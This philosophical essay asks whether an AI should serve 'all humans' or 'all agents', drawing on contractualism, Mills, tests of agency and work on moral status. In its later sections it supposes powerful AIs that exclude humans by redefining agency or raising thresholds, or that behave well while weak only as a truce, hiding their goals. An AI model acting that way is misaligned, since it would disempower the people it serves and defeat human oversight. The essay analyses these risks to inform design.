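People who think humans have a special moral status often point to rationality. Bauer and Svolba note that infants and many other humans are no more rational than some animals. The philosopher Peter Carruthers faces this difficulty in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his 1992 book *The Animals Issue*. Contractualism holds that moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree on to govern how they treat one another. Carruthers assumes for the sake of argument that no animal is a rational agent, and concludes that animals have no rights of their own. Infants aren't rational agents either, but he wants to show that they have rights.

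Carruthers argued in 1992 that the species line is safer than any line drawn within humanity. Children gradually become rational adults, and old people with dementia gradually lose that ability, so people could dispute and abuse any line between the humans who count and those who don't. The gap between humans and other species is much clearer. Rational agents therefore have reason to give all humans the same basic rights, including those who could never have joined the agreement. In an essay also called *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers again holds that infants and senile old people have moral standing and that no animals do.

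This argument concerns which boundary people can safely hold, so it doesn't require every human to be more rational than every animal. It would still apply if someone discovered an unusually rational chimpanzee. It also gives humans a selfish reason to protect the weakest among them, since almost anyone may become senile one day.

*Contractualism and Animals* also warns about drawing the boundary more widely. If someone could speak for animals while people were agreeing on moral rules, Carruthers sees no good theoretical reason why others shouldn't speak for plants, microbes, mountains and ancient buildings. Moret can answer that mountains don't feel. Someone who wants to include all agents has a harder time drawing a line, because even a thermostat acts to keep a room at a set temperature.

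*It's OK to be biased towards humans* defends a boundary around the human species against a different threat. If people base human worth on a trait such as intelligence, a machine with more of it can claim to be their rightful successor, as Asimov's robots did. The essay recommends favouring humans openly, without looking for a deeper reason, since even a machine cleverer than any human can't become more human. Its author would also care about friendly aliens, but cannot say exactly which qualities matter. One commenter suggested a wider class: intelligent beings that are mainly the product of evolution and whose motives nobody has significantly altered. That class is more clearly defined than "agents", but it would exclude every AI that people had trained to be helpful.

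Tanner (2009) explains in *The Argument from Marginal Cases and the Slippery Slope Objection* that critics of human-only rules find it arbitrary to count humans who lack rationality while excluding animals for lacking it. But people may be able to hold an arbitrary line. In *Which slopes are slippery?*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1995) distinguishes the complaint that a slippery slope ends somewhere horrible from the complaint that any stopping place along it is arbitrary. He discusses laws that let scientists experiment on spare embryos from fertility treatment for a limited time. Opponents fear that the limit will be extended until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos.

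It can be reasonable to have a limit somewhere, and fourteen days can be a reasonable choice even though nobody could show that it was better than thirteen or fifteen. *Living on a Slippery Slope* cites Williams for the reply that people can stop a logical slide by drawing a line. But it focuses more on slides with psychological, social, political or judicial causes, which answering the logical argument may do nothing to prevent. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* also lists an arbitrary stopping rule as a way of coping with slippery slopes, along with changing how much power precedents have.

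Whether the fourteen-day limit on embryo research lasts probably depends more on what people could gain by breaking it than on the reasons for choosing fourteen days. Few scientists would ask for more time if they learned little after the tenth day, but the pressure would be intense if a cure for a common disease required sixteen. Incentives currently help to keep the species line in place, because many humans profit from keeping cows outside it and cows can't organise to change it.

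The embryo case also shows a weakness in drawing the boundary around humans. Humans differ clearly from cows, but a fertilised egg develops into a baby gradually, so people dispute when it becomes human. People may also ignore a clear boundary, as slaveholders did when they bought and sold both people and horses, though they could tell them apart.

### A clear edge or a wide circle

A library that lends to everyone living in its town serves a medium-sized group with a clear boundary. A library that lends to everyone who loves reading serves a much larger group, but its rule is easier for a librarian to evade if he wants to keep a new novel for himself. He can more easily doubt that his next-door neighbor truly loves reading than deny that she lives in town.

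"All humans" works more like the town rule, and "all agents" more like the rule about readers. This seriously challenges the claim that wide rules leave less room for self-serving redefinition. The group of all humans already includes eight billion people, and almost everyone can tell who belongs to it. Widening it to all agents replaces "human", a fairly plain word, with "agent", whose meaning is disputed.

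A defender of the wider circle can reply that a member's safety depends on her distance from the boundary as well as on how sharp the boundary is. The word "agent" is vague when applied to thermostats, insects and companies, but an interpreter could argue about thousands of such cases without threatening any adult human. Self-interested shifts in the boundary as small as those in the meat experiments would endanger only beings near it. The boundary of "human" is sharper, but a woman who had moved her mind into a computer, as Cannell expects people to do, would be very close to it.

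This seems to be the best reply, but it works only if interpreters shift the boundary a little at a time. An AI far more capable than humans might decide that real agency starts well above the human level, and so exclude all humans at once. If the AI were built to serve "all humans" instead, it could exclude them only by ignoring the meaning of "human", which is much plainer than that of "agent".

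A designer could combine the two rules and tell the AI to serve all humans and any other agents. Nobody could then exclude a living human by arguing about agency, and the woman in the computer could qualify either as a human or as an agent. But living humans would get their protection from the clause about humans, which a designer could adopt without including other agents.

Serving all agents may still help if other beings gain power. Arbital leaves out animals partly because they can't object, and the same reasoning supports including anyone who can. A being capable of fighting over the boundary is almost certainly an agent, so a rule that serves all agents would exclude few beings with both the power and a reason to attack it. A human-only rule looks like an obvious choice partly because everyone now discussing the boundary is human, but it would leave out every AI, however powerful. If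 AIs with interests of their own came to outnumber humans three to one, they might object to a rule serving "all humans" much as women would object to one serving "all men".

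## Who decides what counts as an agent

Under a rule to serve all agents, no one can exclude a person by removing her name from a list, but they can still exclude her by denying that she is an agent. The argument for wide rules assumes that this denial is harder to get away with than disputing who belongs to a chosen group. But people who professed principles about "all men" or "all persons" have often left out most of humanity, and the tests of agency that researchers have proposed all leave choices to whoever applies them.

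### Less than a person

The philosopher Charles Mills examined such exclusions in *The Racial Contract* (1997). Social contract theory holds that legitimate government rests on an agreement among free and equal people. European writers developed it mainly between 1650 and 1800, while Europeans were also seizing land and enslaving people on other continents. Mills argues that a second, often unspoken agreement reconciled the theory with these practices by limiting the social contract to white people. It classed everyone else as "subpersons", who looked human but had fewer rights.

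Mills thinks that slavery and conquest, often described as failures to live up to a universal ideal, faithfully followed a different one. A planter could believe that all persons have equal rights and own slaves without feeling any contradiction, because he didn't count his slaves as full persons. Immanuel Kant defined persons simply as rational beings, which sounds broad, but he also taught that races differ in their inborn capacity for reason. Mills, following the philosopher Emmanuel Eze, concludes that full personhood for Kant depended on race.

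The grounds for exclusion changed over time. Early colonists excluded people as heathens, but heathens could convert and then claim to be treated as fellow Christians. Race suited the colonists better because it lasted a lifetime. Later writers tried to prove that non-white people reasoned less well by measuring skulls, facial angles and eventually IQ, and Mills observes that they kept reaching the same conclusion with different measures. In his formal definition of the racial contract, which the course text *Unit 5* reprints, he allows for this by calling the criteria for being white "shifting" and labeling them C1, C2, C3 and so on.

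The people excluded had little chance to correct the mistake. American slaves could not testify against their masters, nor could Aboriginal Australians testify against white settlers. An AI that wrongly decided someone was not an agent might likewise dismiss her protests, because it assumed she had no goals of her own.

Mills's history is good evidence that universal wording doesn't prevent exclusion, but it can't show that such wording made exclusion easier, because he doesn't compare universal contracts with openly narrow ones. He also says the ideal of equal persons was a powerful challenge to feudalism, which had ranked the worth of serfs, monks and knights, and he notes that the contract's formal terms later expanded to cover everyone. A defender of wide rules could reply that universal wording at least gave excluded people something to appeal to.

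But exclusion continued after the words had changed. In 1990 two former employees of a large New York employment agency revealed that clients who didn't want black workers asked for "All American" applicants. The agency marked black applicants by reversing the initials of the counsellor who placed them.

### Tests of agency

A designer might hope to avoid this history by giving the AI a scientific test of agency instead of a word to interpret. Many such tests start from the ideas of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view that people can understand a thing through its physics, its design, or its beliefs and desires. He called the last approach the intentional stance. Someone playing a chess computer does better by assuming it wants to win than by studying its circuits, and in Dennett's view that usefulness justifies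 treating the computer as having goals.

Whether it is useful to treat something as an agent depends on who is predicting its behavior. An engineer may not need to think of a thermostat as wanting anything, and an AI that could predict people from their brain chemistry might not need to think of them as wanting things either. Dennett answered that such a predictor would still miss a real pattern in what people do. That is a reason to count people as agents, but it protects them only if the AI accepts it.

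In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test for agency. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Cannell had this definition in mind when he suggested that agency is fairly easy to recognise.

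In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Choosing right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left wins it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns about the change and starts choosing left passes the test.

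The mouse first has to learn about the change, and the experimenter decides how many trials it gets. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a human about a change, because humans understand language. An infant or an animal may need many trials, so an experimenter who allows only a few will find fewer agents.

He must also decide where the system ends. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the process that trains an AI system as an agent, but generally not the trained system, because it has stopped adapting.

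The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. Kenton and colleagues describe an AI made of two parts, one that rates possible actions and one that picks among them. A detailed model of this AI contains two agents, while a coarser model contains only one. Their procedure also fails when a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, because it assigns all their decisions to one agent. They hope to fix this, but the error is awkward for a test that might decide whom an AI serves, since a perfectly loyal assistant would share its user's goal.

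Cannell suggested a related definition, that agents are systems that keep a high capacity to influence the future. Empowerment would then be both what the AI provides and what qualifies a system to receive it. The woman in the hall with four doors has 2 bits of empowerment, but she has none if someone locks all four. Judged at that moment, she would no longer be an agent, and the AI would have no reason to let her out. She would still count as one over her whole life, but the definition doesn't specify what period to consider.

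### Scoring goals

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a score rather than a yes or no. The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Their mouse also chooses between two directions, and it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes random movement gives each choice a probability of one half, which has a natural logarithm of –0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but sometimes errs predicts better, with an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = –0.50. The score is the difference, 0.19.

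A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system for an outcome it cannot influence. In a larger grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that as they enlarged the target, perfect behaviour scored lower for the intended goal, because hitting a big target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

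The result depends heavily on what the examiner measures. If he counts a system's own actions as the outcome, any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the highest possible score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. If he doesn't measure the outcome a system actually pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. They therefore treat the score as evidence about goals, and warn that a system may have goals even when the score gives no evidence of them.

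### Whether any test can avoid these choices

Abel and colleagues think any judgment about what counts as an agent depends on earlier choices. On a standard account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that judging each of these conditions requires such a choice. If a man explores a room with a stick, an observer can draw his boundary at his hand or at the tip of the stick. An observer can also say that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A device that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if the link between input and output has to change.

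They call a full set of these choices a reference frame. They give a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. One candidate is Dennett's idea that we should choose whichever is most useful. If a rule for recognizing agents used that standard, a self-interested judge could choose the frame most useful to himself.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system. They look instead at how a system processes information. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they do. Kagan and colleagues hold that a system must be Class III to be an agent, but that being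 Class III isn't enough.

This narrows the judge's options, but he still has to describe the system. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch a heater fully on or off, in Class II. This may be justified, since some thermostats in effect remember whether the heater was last on. Both kinds fail, so the distinction doesn't change the result here. It would matter more for a language model, whose stored parameters stay fixed while people use it but whose response to each new word depends on the whole conversation. A judge could call that a fixed rule with a memory, or a rule that keeps changing.

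Newer tests for agency in AI systems add criteria. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements: a standing intent, perception of the situation, a sense of what is significant, selection among options under constraints, and revision after feedback. A system can qualify with only partial versions of these, so someone has to decide how much of each is enough.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that assigns AI systems to levels used as thresholds for managing risk. On its scale for purpose, a system at level 0 has no goals, one at level 1 can restate a goal but easily loses it, and one at level 4 directs itself across many contexts. Systems show purpose partly by resisting attempts to divert them. That makes sense if the aim is to find dangerous machines, but if the test were used to decide whom to serve, it would favour an AI that resists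 redirection over one that obeys.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, observe that there is not yet an established way to reliably attribute goals to such systems. They asked a language model to move through small grids to a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Examiners might disagree about whether the key was a distraction or a second goal.

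They also looked inside the model and decoded a rough map of the grid and plans for several moves ahead. The model's actions broadly matched both. This kind of evidence helps because a system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, or may hide its goal by behaving well. But it isn't available for most beings an AI might have to judge, and someone must still decide which internal patterns count as a goal.

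### Seven cases

The table applies three of these tests to seven cases. Kenton and colleagues themselves discuss thermostats, firms and trained AI systems. The other answers are attempts to apply the tests to cases their inventors didn't have in mind.

| Case | Dennett: does assuming goals help predict it? | Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt? | MacDermott and colleagues: does its behaviour fit a goal? |
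|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A little, though its design predicts it well | Not alone, but yes with its designers | Yes, if the examiner measures room temperature |
| Bee colony | Yes | Yes, for example when food moves | Yes, if he treats the colony as one system |
| Infant | Yes, for food and comfort | Yes, given enough trials | Yes for a few outcomes, no for most |
| Person in a coma | Hardly at all | No | No, because she can't act to influence anything |
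| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he measures profit |
| Language model | Yes | Often within a conversation, but its stored parameters don't change | It depends on the task and the outcome measured |
| Ecosystem | Rarely | Its members would, but the whole might not | Only for an outcome such as stability, which he must choose |

The person in a coma does worst on these tests, and the company that runs her hospital passes easily. A judge could include her by considering her past and possible recovery as well as her present state, much as Kenton and colleagues include the thermostat's designers. None of the tests requires this, and an insurer paying for her bed would gain if the judge excluded her. A rule that combined the two circles would cover her under its clause about humans, without any of this argument.

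The dispute over bees is about whether a colony is one agent or tens of thousands. A colony can lose thousands of bees and recover, so a beekeeper would rather have the AI serve the colony than each bee. A company's owners would want more agents counted, because the AI would serve them twice if it counted both them and their company.

The makers of a language model could benefit from denying that it is an agent or from claiming that it is part of one. If they want to owe the model nothing, they can point out that its parameters no longer change. If they want a larger share of the AI's help, they can present the model and its training process as one agent, which would include the company.

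It is hard to say whether an ecosystem is an agent, let alone what would empower it. A forest contains foxes and rabbits with opposed goals, and ecologists can predict how it will change from birth rates and rainfall without supposing that it wants anything. A developer who plans to build there would accept that description, while a group that expects to speak for the forest would prefer to describe it as acting to keep itself stable.

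Healthy adults pass all three tests under any ordinary description, so their distance from the boundary protects them. Infants and people in comas have much less protection.

### Limiting the judge's discretion

A designer could set the threshold of agency very low, so that anything with a trace of goal-directed behaviour counts as an agent. With a threshold of 0.01 on MacDermott and colleagues' scale, a mouse would need to head for the cheese only about 57 per cent of the time to qualify. An interpreter would struggle to exclude an ordinary animal, as with Moret's low threshold for sentience.

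But a low threshold makes luck more important. In 50 trials, a mouse that moved at random would have about a one-in-three chance of scoring above 0.01, because running from the cheese counts as much as running towards it. A judge could help or harm borderline candidates by choosing the number of trials. A low threshold would also still exclude the person in a coma, whose score is exactly zero. And if nearly everything qualifies, self-interested people can switch from excluding agents to multiplying them, even before anyone builds machines for that purpose.

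Under graded weight, which Cannell suggested, the AI gives a being more weight the stronger the evidence that it is an agent, with no cutoff. If a biased examiner lowers the mouse's score from 0.19 to 0.17, the mouse loses about a tenth of its weight, whereas a threshold of 0.18 would exclude it entirely. With graded weight, biases as small as those in the meat experiments would do little damage to any one being.

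However, an adult human far above a threshold would still count fully if a judge lowered her score slightly, whereas under graded weight any such change would make her count for less. MacDermott and colleagues' maximum score also rises with the number of choices, so ten separate choices between two options allow a score of 6.93, ten times the limit for one. An AI that made millions of decisions could outweigh a human on that measure. The designer could cap the weight at a certain score, so that humans and anything more capable all count fully. This seems better than leaving the weight unlimited, but whoever chooses the cap can still favour those just above it.

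Under a presumption of inclusion, the AI treats a being as an agent until someone shows that it isn't. The philosopher Jonathan Birch defends a similar approach to sentience in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He argues that if there is a realistic possibility that a being can feel, people should take precautions in proportion to the risk. He also argues that panels of ordinary citizens should help decide which precautions are proportionate.

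In the reservoir example, this presumption would keep the widow's water running until the committee proved its case against her. It would also reverse the rule of evidence that Mills describes, under which non-white people's claims to knowledge generally counted only if white people confirmed them. A self-interested judge can easily produce doubt, but under this presumption he could not exclude anyone on doubt alone.

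He can still argue that the possibility of agency isn't realistic, or that a very small precaution is proportionate. People who want to add members can also exploit the presumption, because Abel and colleagues provide a way to interpret almost any device as having goals. Birch's original version might protect the person in a coma better than one about agency would, because she may be able to feel even if she cannot act. But a designer who protected her for that reason would be serving sentient beings as well as agents.

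The remaining remedy is a judge with no stake, like the committee from another valley. Such a judge is much harder to find for a universal rule, because the rule covers every agent and anyone able to decide what counts as an agent is almost certainly one too. Each being the judge admits may compete with the judge for the AI's help. An AI judge might have interests of its own, or might have learned its judgement from people who do.

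Expert advisers also have employers. *Discovering Agents* and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* were written mostly by researchers at DeepMind or its successor, Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems. Kagan works at Cortical Labs, which builds computers that use living brain cells. Nothing in these researchers' papers suggests that their employment influenced their conclusions, and Kenton and colleagues are open about where their method fails. But if agency decided who received an AI's help, such companies would have a large stake in how it was defined.

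Having no money at stake may not make a judge impartial either. Mills notes that even the poorest white people could take pride in not being on the other side of the colour line, so a judge may gain status from an exclusion that earns him no money. Blind assessment could reduce this problem. The judge would receive records of what a system did, stripped of anything that revealed whether it was a company, a colony or a chatbot, and would score them by a method he couldn't change. He would then have little idea which answer favoured him. The person who prepared the records would still know what the system was and would decide which outcomes to include.

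## What protects humans once they are the weaker party

Even an impartial judge's ruling that humans are agents helps them only if those with power respect it. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone regret provoking them. Hume thought we would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but that justice would not restrain us. They would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it.

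This follows from Hume's view that justice exists because it is useful. People usually have enough to live on but not enough to satisfy everyone, and they favour themselves and their friends, so they all gain from rules about property. Those rules stop binding a man after a shipwreck, when he could die if he kept to them. The rules would be pointless between humans and the weak creatures, because humans would lose nothing by ignoring them.

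The creatures can reason, so they would pass most tests of agency, and a rule to serve all agents would cover them. But they couldn't make anyone follow it. If AIs become much stronger than humans, humans may be in the creatures' position, with only the AIs' kindness to rely on.

Hume's own examples suggest that kindness is poor protection. He thought humans already had this kind of power over animals. He also wrote, in the condescending terms of his time, that Europeans imagined they had it over Indians, and then abandoned both justice and the humanity that was supposed to secure gentle treatment.

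In *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks whether it would be all right to snap your fingers to music if doing so somehow killed 10,000 contented cows. Most people would probably say no, even though the cows can't retaliate. But many of those people eat beef. Concern for the weak seems to prevent harm when the strong gain almost nothing from it, but it often gives way when they gain even a small benefit, such as a slightly better meal.

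A physically weaker group can still have some power. Hume wrote that men everywhere were strong enough to tyrannise women, but that women could commonly use charm to break up the alliance among men and gain a share of society's rights. Humans might similarly keep some influence if some AIs liked them enough to side with them against other AIs.

### Having nothing to offer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to show that self-interested people have reason to accept moral limits. When each person pursues only her own advantage, everyone can end up worse off than necessary. Gauthier treats morality as the limits that rational people would agree on to avoid such losses. This gives each person a reason to restrain herself, but only towards those whose cooperation is worth having.

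Suppose a woman working alone can produce 10 units of something that both she and an AI want, and the AI alone can produce 1,000. If they would produce 1,030 together, cooperation creates 20 extra units, and both have a reason to agree on terms. If they would produce only 1,010, there is no extra to divide and the AI has no reason to bargain.

She may be in danger even if she has something to offer. Suppose the AI could use her land to make another 50 units. It would get 1,050 by taking the land but at most 1,020 by cooperating, since she would not accept less than the 10 she can make alone. Gauthier tries to rule out such theft by requiring people who want to cooperate not to first improve their own position by worsening their partner's. But an AI that doesn't want her as a partner has no reason to accept that requirement.

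Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism* that, contrary to a common misreading, contractarian theories don't exclude infants or coma patients just because they can't agree to anything, since the agreement is hypothetical. For the same reason, humans wouldn't lose their place just because they thought too slowly to negotiate with an AI. They could still lose it if the AI would gain nothing from a hypothetical agreement with them.

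Hume's creatures are at risk because they can't hurt anyone, while Gauthier's outsiders are at risk because they have nothing useful to offer. Humans might face only one of these dangers. People who produced nothing of value to an AI could still bargain if they controlled its power supply. People who were useful but defenceless would be more like plough horses, whose owners feed them for their work without asking them to agree to anything.

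### Ranking the strong and setting a minimum

Suppose human capability stays at 10 on some scale while AI capability rises from 5 to 1,000. A rule to serve whoever is most capable covers only humans at first and drops them once AIs pass 10. A rule to serve every being above a threshold of 3 covers both groups throughout, unless someone raises the threshold.

| Capability of AIs | Members under "serve the most capable" | Members under "serve all above 3" | New thresholds that would exclude only the weaker group |
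|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Humans | Humans and AIs | From 5 to just under 10, excluding AIs |
| 12 | AIs | Humans and AIs | From 10 to just under 12, excluding humans |
| 100 | AIs | Humans and AIs | From 10 to just under 100, excluding humans |
| 1,000 | AIs | Humans and AIs | From 10 to just under 1,000, excluding humans |

The threshold gives humans the least protection when they are furthest behind. While AIs are at 5 and humans are at 10, humans can gain by raising it. Once AIs pass 10, they are the ones tempted to raise it. At 12, they would have to choose a number such as 11, which would look like an excuse to exclude humans. At 1,000, they could choose 20, 50 or 500, and might find a respectable reason for any of these, such as the ability to understand a treaty with a million clauses.

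A growing gap in capability also makes it easier to apply a rule that ranks agents. Hume considered giving the most property to the most virtuous, but rejected the idea because merit is hard to judge and everyone is conceited about his own. He thought it could work under an infinitely intelligent ruler. Two humans may argue for years about which of them is more capable, but the answer would be obvious for a human with a capability of 10 and an AI with a capability of 1,000.

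Humans could even lose their place without anyone changing the rule. When humans were the most capable beings, with a capability of 10, the people who wrote it may never have decided whether "above 3" meant a fixed amount or 30 per cent of the highest capability. Both meanings admitted the same beings then. Once AIs pass about 33, 30 per cent of their capability is more than 10, so humans fall below the line under the second meaning.

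### Whether stronger beings would count for more

Nozick found a similar ambiguity in ordinary moral beliefs. Many people think it is acceptable to sacrifice an animal for a large enough benefit to others, but not a person. They may believe it is always wrong to sacrifice a person for any other being, or only that it is wrong to do so for other people or animals. The second belief leaves open whether a person could be sacrificed for some higher kind of being. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* points out that both beliefs give the same answer in every case people have faced, because humans have never met beings who stand to them as they stand to animals.

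Nozick then imagines visitors from another planet who pass through every known human stage of moral development and continue through fourteen more. They claim to have learned in the later stages that they may sacrifice humans for their own well-being, but they can't explain the reasoning to anyone less developed. Humans know that they make mistakes, so they can't simply dismiss the claim. But a later stage may also be a decline, and Nozick gives the example of senility, which people reach only after passing through other stages.

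Allen Buchanan (2009), in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, doubts that any moral status is higher than a person's. He discusses humans who improve their minds with technology, but the same question arises for AIs. On the view he favours, a being is a person if it can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable by them. People already differ greatly in how well they do this, yet we don't think the best reasoners have a stronger right to life. Buchanan expects that improving these abilities further would produce enhanced people with the same status as everyone else. In a later reply to a critic, he allowed that superior beings might be more admirable than us, but still denied that they would count for more morally.

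The best-known account of this kind of equality is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls thought people are equal in this way if they have, to a minimum degree, the capacity to form a conception of their own good and to act from a sense of justice. Having more of either capacity gives someone no greater claim to just treatment, just as points inside a circle are all equally inside it, whatever their distance from the centre. A human at 10 and an AI at 1,000 would therefore have an equal claim to just treatment, as long as both had these capacities to the minimum degree.

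The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts that people are equal despite their differences, but doubts that this rules out a higher moral status. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar 2012) compares moral status to a place at a language school. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, and learning a little more Spanish won't move any of them up, but learning a lot more will. Personhood could work the same way, with every human in the same class and room for another class above. In Rawls's picture, the higher class would be a smaller circle inside the original one.

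Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons" whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our existing abilities wouldn't raise their status, but thinks that entirely new abilities might, such as perhaps feeling another being's experiences directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. Our own higher capacities seem to have emerged from simpler ones in animals.

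McMahan also illustrates what a higher moral status might mean in practice. If everyone agrees that killing one innocent person is permissible when it is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder, he finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would also justify killing one ordinary person, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. On these figures, humans would keep most of their present protection. McMahan admits that his speculations prove nothing, but he finds it "too congenial to be true" that the only important line in moral status should fall just below us.

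### How much a lower rank would cost

Agar expects humans to lose much more. He assumes that the superior beings, whom he calls post-persons, never abuse their power and treat humans exactly as they deserve. We think it permissible to run painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for people, but we wouldn't do this to a person, however valuable the result. Agar asks whether people have this protection because they can reason or because nobody has a higher status. If it depends on having the highest status, people would lose it when post-persons arrived, even though their own abilities had not changed.

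Agar thinks this second explanation more likely, because beings of higher status already use those of lower status. We feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys. He also doubts that humans would share in the benefits. Monkeys help researchers understand Parkinson's disease, but a doctor who put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list for treatment would face an outcry. Thomas Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also rejects Buchanan's response to such worries. But he suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar answers that the known differences in status, such as the one between sheep and people, matter a lot in everyday life.

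He argues for a higher moral status in a similar way. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and people have more, so he thinks something further up the scale would probably have even more. He doesn't expect us to be able to describe what would qualify a being for this status, because anyone who fully understood the necessary kind of reasoning could do it and would already qualify. He would defer to sincere beings with better minds, just as he trusts mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

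Three categories are a small sample, and people drew them up and put themselves at the top. If self-interest affects how people rank animals, as the meat experiments suggest, the pattern may be better evidence of how the strong behave than of what they are entitled to do. The comparison with mathematicians also has a weakness, because mathematicians gain nothing if Agar believes them about 0.999…, while post-persons would gain experimental subjects if humans believed them about status.

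Still, Agar's scenario exposes a gap in the argument for wide rules. His post-persons count humans as morally important but experiment on them anyway, because they count themselves as more important. A recognition rule determines only who is included, so an AI could apply the widest possible rule and still rank humans so low that being included does little to protect them.

Humans could also lose influence without suffering direct harm. Adults set up political systems that children may not vote in and that some people with cognitive disabilities can't understand. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers whether much more capable beings would have the same right to set up a system too complicated for ordinary humans. People might live comfortably under it but have no say in how it worked, which would be a serious failure for an AI that was supposed to empower them.

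*Weak transhumanism* cites an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower a being's status rather than raise it, because enhanced beings would be less vulnerable and the claims of ordinary humans would therefore come before theirs. Humans would benefit if AIs accepted this view, but they could hardly count on it, since few humans give more vulnerable animals, such as hens, priority over themselves.

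### Taking the human side

Bernard Williams thinks it is a mistake to look for a trait that justifies giving humans special consideration. *The Human Prejudice* gives the example of people trapped in a burning building, whom we try to rescue without asking how well they reason. Critics compare this preference to racism. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves usually fell back on false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such claims. The preference implies that humans matter more to us, not that they matter more to the universe, since in his view nothing matters to the universe.

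Williams discusses an argument he attributes to Nozick, that if we may eat animals because they are less clever than we are, much cleverer visitors may eat us. He notes that a meat eater may care about how much an animal understands rather than how far its understanding falls below ours. His main response is that if the visitors proposed to eat us, we should defend ourselves, and it would be "quite crazy to debate their rights at all".

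Williams is more troubled by the possibility of kinder visitors who are reasonable, benevolent and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to instability, so they plan to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist in the name of humanity. The visitors might even conclude that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone. A human who had given up all loyalty to his species might feel he ought to agree, because any reluctance could be another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left.

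McMahan treats favouritism towards our own kind as a reason to distrust the belief that nobody could rank above us. Williams would accept that we favour our own kind and deny that we should be ashamed of it. Neither position gives powerful AIs a reason to spare humans, and if humans may favour their own kind, AIs might do the same.

Williams's argument is more useful to people who are still deciding whom an AI should serve. His benevolent visitors are much like an AI that serves all agents impartially, and they are dangerous because their concern for everyone might lead them to sacrifice humans. A designer who agreed with Williams would want an AI that sided with humans from the start, even if other beings proved more capable or more numerous.

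Agar would avoid the problem earlier still, by not creating post-persons, beings whose needs would come before our own. He thinks humans couldn't complain about the sacrifices that post-persons rightly imposed on them, but could complain about the people who chose to create post-persons. Since nobody is obliged to create such beings, he concludes that we shouldn't take the risk.

### A truce or a principle

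The argument for wide rules assumes that whoever becomes powerful will still follow them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls explains why they might not. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where neither side could win, they might agree to tolerate each other, but each would stop once it became strong enough. Rawls calls this a modus vivendi, a truce that depends on the balance of power. People who accept toleration as a principle would keep to it even if their own church came to dominate.

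An AI at 5 has an obvious reason to support a threshold of 3, because humans could otherwise exclude it. At 1,000 it no longer has that reason. If it supported the threshold only as a truce, it might then raise the threshold to 50, while an AI that supported it on principle would keep it at 3. At 5, though, both AIs behave the same way, much as Nozick's two beliefs about sacrifice have the same implications until superior beings appear. Years of good behaviour from a weak AI are therefore little evidence of which kind it is.

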